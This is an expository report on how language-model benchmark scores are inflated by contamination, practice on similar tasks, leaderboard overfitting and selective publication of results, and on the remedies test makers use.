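Developers usually clean their training data by deleting text that shares a long run of words or characters with a test item. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that rewording the test items easily defeats this method. They had a language model rephrase the GSM8K test questions until the usual search no longer flagged them. After training on the rephrased questions, Llama 2 13B, a small open model, improved its GSM8K score from 28.7% to 95.3%.

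To see whether ordinary training data contains duplicates of test items, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data used to train the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked. No standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

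The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, which asks for deductions from short stories. Its score rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not been trained on. Its score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, barely changed. The researchers also tried a more realistic proportion, with four reworded copies of each selected item in every 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 or 11 points higher on the unseen items than the same models trained without the copies, although part of the gap for Olmo 3 was due to a drop in the score of the version trained without them.

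Because the gain extended to unseen items, an ordinary held-out set would not have revealed that it came from tuning. A MuSR score obtained through tuning is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more MuSR items, but it does not show that the model has become better at reasoning.

Spiesberger and colleagues could do this study only because Olmo's data are open. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it.

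### Practice at the same kind of task

A model can also improve at a test by practising similar tasks, without seeing the test's items in any form. A model that has seen few multiple-choice questions, for example, may know an answer but fail to pick the right letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons.

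Researchers divided 56 open models into those released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report mixing question-and-answer material into general training. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar practice.

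Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only one of two groups of older models, which recreated the gaps, at 8.6 and 22.3 points. Giving it to both groups removed the gaps. In the second, they took two tests on which newer models had no advantage and rewrote them in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models then came out ahead, although the content of the questions was the same and memorised items would have helped in both formats.

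The newer models could answer more questions, so their scores were not false. But the practice undermined the conclusion that they made better use of their training computation, or that they had more of the knowledge and reasoning the tests are named after. Equal practice is also hard to arrange. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that it takes a lot of extra training, and that suitable material may be expensive or unavailable.

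Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, get around the lack of material by training models on the test's own questions without the answers. The model first trains on a single question with its answer. It then answers each test question several times, and the training rewards the most common answer. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B with special training in reasoning scored on average 27 points higher than the original. After every version, including the original, had trained on the test questions, this lead nearly disappeared. Models that had learned from the worked reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, kept an advantage.

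Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their experiment can't fully establish this, since the practice may itself have taught the original model to reason better. Models improved about equally on questions they had and hadn't practised, which rules out memorisation but not better reasoning. In the paper's other main result, models without special preparation did badly at first on a test of medical diagnosis, but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice. The low scores had understated the models' ability, so preparation can make a score either more or less accurate.

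### Lookalike tasks and borrowed strategies

If a test's items follow a recognisable pattern, developers can generate as many practice tasks as they want. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method. A model invents tasks like the public examples and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, nearly every hidden item is similar to a task the model has trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the result knowledge overfitting and say they cannot tell how much it raised scores.

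Even a thorough search for copied test items can't rule out tuning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for similar meaning as well as shared wording. Such a comparison can catch copied and reworded items, but a training set with no matches could still consist entirely of practice for those benchmarks.

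If a model has trained on lookalike tasks, its test score predicts how well it will do on further items of the same kind. The model may even have become good at that kind of puzzle. But the score does not show a wider ability, such as handling unfamiliar problems, because practice has made the puzzles familiar.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put the strategy into the harness. They study the public examples, work out what tends to succeed, and write it into the prompt or the tools. At the extreme, a harness that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games in ARC-AGI-3. Such a score is accurate for the model and harness together, but it doesn't show that the model itself has the ability, because a person did part of the thinking and would have to do it again for the next kind of task.

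Other aids in a harness help with many different tasks. Asking a model to reason step by step began as a prompting technique, but it helped so broadly that developers later found it worth building into models such as OpenAI's o1.

### Measuring how much of a gain carries over

Whether an improvement helps elsewhere is something evaluators can measure, whatever form the preparation took. They compare the gain on the target test with the gain on related tests that nobody prepared for:

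$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{average gain on related tests}}{\text{gain on the target test}}$$

Suppose preparation raises the score on the target test from 40 to 80, and the scores on three related tests by 1, 2 and 3 points. The related tests gain 2 points on average, so 5% of the 40-point gain carries over, and the system has learned very little beyond the target test. If the related tests had risen by 30 points on average, the carry-over would be 75%, and it would be reasonable to say the system had gained most of an ability.

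Published experiments allow a rough version of this comparison. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained one model on text selected for its similarity to examples from ten standard benchmarks, and another on text chosen by a strong existing method. They then tested both models on 39 other benchmarks.

| Preparation | Gain on target | Gain on other tests | Carry-over |
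|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded MuSR items (version with the largest gain) | 21.9 on unseen items | 1.5 on True Detective | 7% |
| Reworded MBPP items | 7.2 on unseen items | 11.7 on HumanEval, another programming test | 163% |
| Text chosen to match ten benchmarks | 1.7 on the ten | −2.1 on 39 others | below zero |

The MBPP result suggests that training on near-copies of test items can sometimes teach something. But the 163% figure is imprecise, because each score behind it has a standard error of three to four points, and the gain in the denominator is so small that such errors change the ratio a lot. On a single test of 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of around 3.5 points, so a 2-point rise could easily be chance.

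Carry-over also depends on the starting scores. In the worked example, the target's errors fall from 60 to 20, a reduction of two thirds. If the related tests rose from 90 to 92, their errors fell by a fifth, so the carry-over is 30% measured by the share of errors removed, rather than 5% measured by points gained. Neither measure is the correct one. A report should give the raw scores so that readers can see whether the related tests had room to improve.

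Developers can isolate the effect of a given batch of training by testing the same model with and without it. Outsiders usually have to compare successive releases, which differ in many ways, but they can still learn whether progress was broad. On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the test that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That gain could reflect better programming, better preparation for the test, or both. A natural check is to compare it with the same models' gains over the same months on programming tests that attracted less attention.

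### Which tests count as related?

A related test should require the ability that the target test is supposed to measure, and its difficulty should not depend on the target's format or source. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open model, pairs the tests that guided development with unseen tests of the same core skills, chosen in advance. It then checks whether development choices that helped on the first set also helped on the second. Choosing in advance matters because anyone who picks the related tests afterwards can get almost any answer.

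Two controls in the study by Spiesberger and colleagues could have missed a real improvement in reasoning. True Detective resembles MuSR, but Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing gives about 24%. The test was so hard for the model that a modest improvement in reasoning might not have raised its score. The control for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was a set of school science questions, and a model could become much better at logic puzzles without knowing any more science. The researchers acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend controls that come from the same field as the benchmark and on which the model scores well above chance.

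A change of format is one of the most informative differences, because Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicts similar rankings better than a shared concept does. In *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, Kim and Kim (2026) suggest building variants in pairs, where one keeps the rule needed for the solution but changes the colours, objects or layout, and the other keeps the appearance but changes the rule. A system that has learned the rule should handle the new appearance and notice when the rule changes, while a system that has instead learned what the puzzles look like will tend to fail at least one of these tests.

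Experiments can also partly show how closely two tests are related. The Apple researchers targeted training text at one benchmark at a time. Targeting easy school science questions gave a score of 48.1% on MMLU, close to the 48.9% from targeting all ten benchmarks together. Targeting WinoGrande, which tests ambiguous pronouns, gave 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, though it did help on another test of language understanding. MMLU is therefore much more closely related to the school science questions than to WinoGrande, at least for small models trained this way.

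There is no natural point at which tuning stops and ability begins, so measuring how far a gain in score carries over is more informative than reporting a single carry-over figure. The gain can be measured on new items in the same format, then on the same ability in another format, the same ability in another field, and a different ability. It will normally shrink across these four tests. If it is gone by the second, the system was tuned to the format. If it lasts through the third but disappears at the fourth, the score supports a claim about one ability but not about general ability.

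### The objection from human study

We don't conclude that students who pass after practising on past papers have learned nothing, so it is fair to ask why a model's practice should count against it. Broad enough practice does seem to produce broad ability. When the Apple researchers aimed their training text at the 39 varied benchmarks, the model also did slightly better than the baseline on the ten they had not targeted, scoring 65.0% against 64.8%. In smaller experiments, going from one target to five made little difference to scores on unseen tests, but adding more after that reliably helped.

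Practice is not a fault in itself, as the objection says, and the carry-over comparison doesn't treat it as one. A model that learns a skill from practice tests will score well on related tests, just as a student who learns algebra from past papers can do algebra elsewhere. Teachers worry about the student who has only memorised sample answers and can't do this. Researchers who study animal minds are stricter still. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes a set of tasks for testing AI systems the way psychologists test animals, explains that these researchers consider a subject's earlier training and its familiarity with the apparatus before they credit it with an ability.

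The amount of practice also differs. A student may work through a few dozen past papers and has to rely on understanding the subject to answer the kinds of question those papers didn't include. A developer can generate millions of similar tasks for a system to practice on, which may leave few kinds of question it hasn't seen.

If training covers every possible case, it hardly matters for a narrow claim that a test was solved by tuning. A program with a stored reply to every position in noughts and crosses plays perfectly, so it would be odd to say that it cannot really play. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a much more ambitious version, in which developers bring all common tasks within the range of the training data. A model trained this way might be useful for nearly everything people ask of it, even if it generalised poorly. The researchers accept this as a valid aim, but say that its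 supporters should be open about having given up the usual separation between training and test.

Such a model scores at or near zero on Chollet's efficiency criterion because its training examples already contain the solutions. People who define AGI by what a system can do need not object if the training covers every task, but it covers only common ones, and new software, laws and jobs keep creating more. Chollet and colleagues point out that extending AI to a new field takes specialised and fairly expensive work to collect knowledge and build ways of checking answers. If people have to do that work for each new field, the model's range grows only as fast as they do it.

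The verdict changes if the system creates its own practice. A system that met an unfamiliar task, invented exercises, checked its answers and became competent would be studying much as a person does. It could use the same method that developers use to mass-produce similar puzzles, but nobody would have known the task beforehand or designed the practice for it. Under Chollet's formula, the system would still score lower for using a great deal of practice, but it would no longer score zero, because it would have found the solution itself.

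## Do hidden test sets prevent overfitting?

Keeping a test set secret prevents models from memorising its answers, but developers can still overfit to it because they learn their scores, and each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A team that submits thousands of models and keeps whichever scores best gradually fits its work to the test without seeing the questions. In theory this can do a great deal of damage, but it did surprisingly little in the cases researchers have checked.

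### What a score gives away

A score on a finite test is an estimate of the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of all items of that kind that it would get right. If many models take the test, some will get lucky. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for *k* models that developers fixed before seeing any scores, on a test of *n* randomly drawn items:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

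The exponential part comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of *n* independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. The factor *k* comes from adding up the risk for every model. If the right-hand side is set to a tolerable risk δ, the margin of error is:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 models, 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.073, so with 95% probability all thousand scores are within about 7 points of their true values. The margin would be 4.3 points for a single model and 9.4 for a million, because it depends on the number of models only through a logarithm.

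The guarantee fails once developers look at a score before deciding what to submit next, as nearly all do. Their choice of the next model then depends on the same items it will be tested on, so the model's luck on those items is not independent of how they chose it.

Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack that needs no model. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many sheets of random guesses, throws away those that score below 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of the rest. Each remaining sheet agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random sheets and 1,000 questions, a normal approximation puts the final sheet's score at about 71%, though it would get 50% on new questions. The 7-point margin still holds for the random sheets but not for the final sheet, which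 is 21 points off because it was built from their scores. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack's gain is at least of order √(*k*/*n*), whereas the margin for models fixed in advance grows only with √(ln *k*/*n*).

### Giving away less

The simplest remedy is a second hidden set that the organisers use only once. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, splits its test items this way. A public leaderboard shows scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. This protects the final result, but the public leaderboard scores can still become inaccurate.

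In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which makes it safer to reuse the same hidden items. It scores each model on both the training data and the hidden set. If the two scores are close, the developer gets only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the hidden-set score with random noise added. The threshold is also slightly random, and the organiser stops answering after giving out too many hidden-set scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that such noise-adding methods support quadratically more queries than an ordinary hidden set in the worst case. The reusable holdout is hard to apply to language models because they usually have no training set drawn from the same source as the test.

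Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is made for leaderboards:

1. The organiser grades each new submission on the hidden set without revealing the result.
2. If it beats the team's previous best by a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best score again.

Random answer sheets rarely beat the best one so far, so the attacker soon stops learning anything. If each improvement must be at least one point, a team's score can improve about a hundred times at most, so there are few possible sequences of feedback to exploit. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the developers choose their submissions. In a version without a preset margin, an improvement has to exceed one standard error of the difference between the new submission and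 the previous best.

Rerunning 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest through the Ladder barely changed the ranking. A drawback is that developers don't find out how their weaker submissions did. The method also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

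### ImageNet, rebuilt

Image researchers used none of these protections. For almost a decade they compared models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures, often tuning directly on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested how this had affected the scores in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets by following the original procedures. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object.

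Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, as this selection from the ImageNet results shows:

| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
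| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The 11-point drop is large, but its pattern across models is evidence against severe overfitting. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning, yet their scores fell slightly less than those of older models. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 it corresponded to 1.7.

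Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were harder. From the same pool of photographs, they made three correctly labelled test sets that differed in how often workers had selected each picture as an example of its class. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test when the pictures were those selected most often, and 12 points lower when they were chosen to match the original selection rates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that even this matching was biased because it relied on noisy estimates of the selection rates. After they measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting could account for part of that remainder if it lowered every model's score on the new test by the same amount, because that would not change the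 rankings.

For claims about AGI, the unstable scores matter more than the stable rankings, because a claim that a system has reached human level is about its score. The ImageNet scores moved by 14 points depending on how the researchers picked photographs from the same pool. Human scores may not shift in the same way. In an initial check on CIFAR-10, the new pictures that were hardest for models did not noticeably lower human accuracy.

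### Thousands of submissions on Kaggle

Kaggle offers a cleaner experiment because it splits its test items at random into public and private parts. The two parts should be equally hard, so a large gap between the scores on them suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was typically under one point of accuracy.

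One speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and a public set of 3,171 items, which is far more than enough for the random-sheet attack to seriously inflate public scores. But the contest's top submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

Among the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, five had larger gaps between public and private scores, and all five had other problems. One had not split its items properly at random, another took its roughly 4,000 items from brain recordings of only seven people, and the remaining three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting, though they call for broader study before this is treated as a general rule. Few tests of language models come close to that size. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 items and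 Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500.

### Why the worst case did not happen

The random-sheet attack works because someone deliberately combines small lucky gains from many scores. Ordinary developers mostly check whether a new model beats their best one and drop it if it doesn't. Blum and Hardt point out that this amounts to following the Ladder without knowing it.

Developers also try a narrow range of models. A model usually has to come from a standard training method and do well on the training data before anyone tests it, so most of the models that could exploit the test's quirks are never submitted. The submitted models make many of the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, against the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar models tend to get lucky on the same pictures,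 so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a fluke. By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures are enough to score about 257,000 models fixed in advance, with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

These results don't show that hidden tests of language models are safe. Both replications concern models whose developers mostly had a known training set, while a language model's training data may include the test questions. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that the results on reuse deeply surprised them, but they regard leaks as the bigger danger. In a contest to detect alien radio signals, experienced organisers processed the files in order of their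 correct labels and forgot to reset the timestamps, which let contestants work out the answers.

### Publishing only the best of many versions

Developers can also raise their reported score on a hidden test by entering many versions and reporting the highest score, even if they learn nothing from the feedback.

Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and gives each the same kind of 400-item test. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. So the company can expect the highest-scoring version to get about 55%, a gain of 5 points from luck alone. With 10,000 items, the gain would be 1 point.

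The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies were testing many versions under anonymous labels and publishing only one score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 with the separate image leaderboard included. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

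To test how much ratings vary by chance, the same model was submitted twice under different labels. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the ratings of the identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best result. The response also says that LMArena's rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

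The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equal versions playing equal opponents, so LMArena's figure is reasonable if the gain comes only from luck. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The margins in the identical-model experiment were about ±21 points, and with that much noise the best of 27 equal versions would gain around 21 points.

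The larger simulated gains also include real differences between versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the operators, objects to counting these differences because benchmarks are meant partly to help companies find their best models. Fresh votes after release will also average out any luck in the published score. But the version voters like best isn't necessarily the most capable, and new votes from the same kind of voter won't reveal the difference.

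For example, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a model customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that Meta had released to the public. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena conversations raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The gain still looks like domain-specific overfitting.

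Arena has since tightened its rules. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, its score was provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a score ready for launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private versions, whose results go only to the company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena above all to publish every score. Willison similarly complained that the operators' first response did not address cherry-picking.

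### Who gets to see the questions

A hidden test set prevents overfitting only by people who can't see it. Sculley and colleagues list FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI, among the benchmarks that rely on unreleased questions. But OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model, far above earlier results.

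In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the test, but a company that can see the problems can also use them to choose between model versions or decide which skills to train, which a promise not to train on them doesn't rule out. A separate set without solutions is better evidence because outsiders can compare a model's scores on the two sets. With 50 problems, though, the standard error is about 6 percentage points when a model solves a quarter of them.

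Payment can create a conflict of interest even if the customer never sees a test question. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. A business that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks has a reason to please them, whether or not it acts on that reason.

### Secrecy against reproducibility

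Publishing the questions lets anyone check the scores, but it also lets developers train on the test. If organisers keep the questions secret, outsiders have to trust them. Two groups of researchers have proposed different solutions to this problem.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (its questions and answer keys) private while publishing its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher keeps live questions confidential but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They are less clear about scoring rules, which they first class as private content but later want organisers to explain publicly. Scoring rules should be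 public, because outsiders cannot tell what a score means without them.

In a paper for Kaggle, Sculley and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of questions can stay secret. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the organiser has to send the questions there, and the developer could record them. They would therefore treat a test as leaked once anyone has sent it to such a model. Where robustness and reproducibility conflict, they choose robustness, and they want a steady supply of new contests that test all the models on the same new tasks at once. In one contest, competitors predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had found out. In another, the organisers froze the submitted programs for three months and then tested them on software problems reported during that time.

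A test is about as secure as it can be when its answers don't exist yet. But Kaggle's strictest format requires entrants to hand over their models to run offline. This excludes the leading commercial models, which are behind most claims of AGI, unless their owners provide copies. Organisers can still test these models once on new questions and then retire the questions, which is expensive but workable. The ARC Prize Foundation compromises by keeping some items semi-private and others fully private.

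Sculley and colleagues would also replace reproducible tests with repeatable procedures for making new ones. However, scores on tests made by the same procedure may not be comparable. When Recht and colleagues closely followed ImageNet's well-documented procedure to make a new test set, models scored about 12 points lower on it. New contests can therefore rank today's models, but a rise from 70% one year to 80% the next may not mean that models improved. To measure progress, organisers would have to run some older models again on each new set.

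Some organisers compromise by publishing half their questions, so outsiders can check part of the result and compare scores on the two halves. But developers can also learn what to practise from the public half, and from the detailed public design that Truong and colleagues want.

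## What else makes a test hard to prepare for?

Developers can't see the questions in a hidden test set, but they usually know what kind of questions it contains and can practise on similar ones. Test makers have tried several other safeguards, most of which also work mainly against memorisation.

### Tasks revealed at the contest

Organisers can keep a task secret until it is too late to prepare for it. The General Game Playing competition, which Stanford researchers started in 2005, did this with games. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, had a short time to study them, and then played without human help. Deep Blue's chess knowledge would not have helped with these games. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 by simulating many games from the current position and favouring the moves that did best. This method works for almost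 any game that can be written in the formal language, so the contest rewarded generality, but only across games. The early contests didn't include games with chance or hidden information.

In 2011, Shimon Whiteson and colleagues made a related proposal for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. They used the term "evaluation overfitting" for tuning a method to the environments used to judge it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their remedy as training and testing on several environments drawn from a distribution. If researchers declare the distribution in advance, developers know the range of environments but not which ones will come up. Whiteson and colleagues tried this on three standard control problems with a simple learning method.

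*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures how the number of training levels affects an agent's performance on new ones. Its test, CoinRun, is a platform game with computer-generated levels, some for training and others for testing. Agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfit somewhat with 16,000. An agent that trains on enough levels will do well on new ones, but it has only learned to play CoinRun.

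Contest tasks can also leak early. Sculley and colleagues describe an earthquake prediction contest whose test data had appeared in a research paper, with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it.

### New versions of old questions

Another option is to turn existing questions into templates and generate new versions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with 100 problems from GSM8K, replacing the names and numbers with variables and generating 50 versions of each problem. It tested 25 models. A further set of problems added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Two models subtracted those five from the total.

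| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that most of the drops in the middle column could be due to chance. A score near 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. By their test, even Gemma's drop of 7.9 points was not significant. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

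They also noticed that the new versions could involve harder arithmetic. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that larger numbers alone would lower the score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, by 4.5 points on this template. Its score fell by 5.9 points over all templates.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that a system that truly understood a problem would solve it every time, whatever names it contained. This is a fair point about names but a weaker one about numbers, because someone who understands a problem perfectly can still make a mistake in long addition.

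Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for which versions come from the same problem. Eight models changed significantly. The new versions did contain larger numbers, and controlling for that removed the effect in four of them. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write code instead of doing the calculations itself, which suggests its problem was arithmetic. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. All 20 were small by current standards, so these results are limited evidence about leading models.

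The drop from irrelevant clauses was far too large to be chance, but it may have happened because some of the clauses seemed relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with 945 new clauses, because Apple had not released the originals, and found a similar drop. GPT-5.5 then screened out every clause that a sensible solver might think relevant, such as a remark that the same bags held 8 kg last season. On the 117 questions that remained, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0 to 2 points below their usual level. The version of GPT-4o was the one current in 2024, so better models can't explain the difference. The screening may have kept the clauses that were easiest to ignore. With only 117 questions, a drop of a few points can't be ruled out, but a 30-point drop would have been obvious.

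Newer models mostly cope well with superficial changes. When *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded mathematics problems, GPT-5's score fell by less than 1%, two Claude models' scores fell by 3.27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved. Smaller models vary more. On versions of problems from the 2025 AIME contest, *VAR-MATH* (2025) reports a drop of 4.6% for one open model and 21.2% for another. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 variants of the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and odd formatting well. All four models' scores collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and all four did badly on problems with an impossible premise, where they tended to calculate an answer instead of objecting.

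Changes to programming tasks have had larger effects. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Test makers could check by giving both versions to programmers who have seen neither.

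Variants expose a model that has learned particular questions, but developers can train models on variants too. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 generated problems, each with one extra step or condition. It did slightly better on new problems of that kind and worse on problems with two additions. Generated items can also contain accidental clues, as RAVEN's answer choices did. Sculley and colleagues report that in the contest to detect alien radio signals, the organisers generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background, and this tiny difference was enough to tell them apart.

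### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a question that was written after its training ended. LiveBench therefore adds new problems every month from recent competitions and other sources, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming problems was published, so evaluators can score a model using only those published after its training ended. Its makers found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards, around the model's release. GPT-4's results on Codeforces had shown the same pattern.

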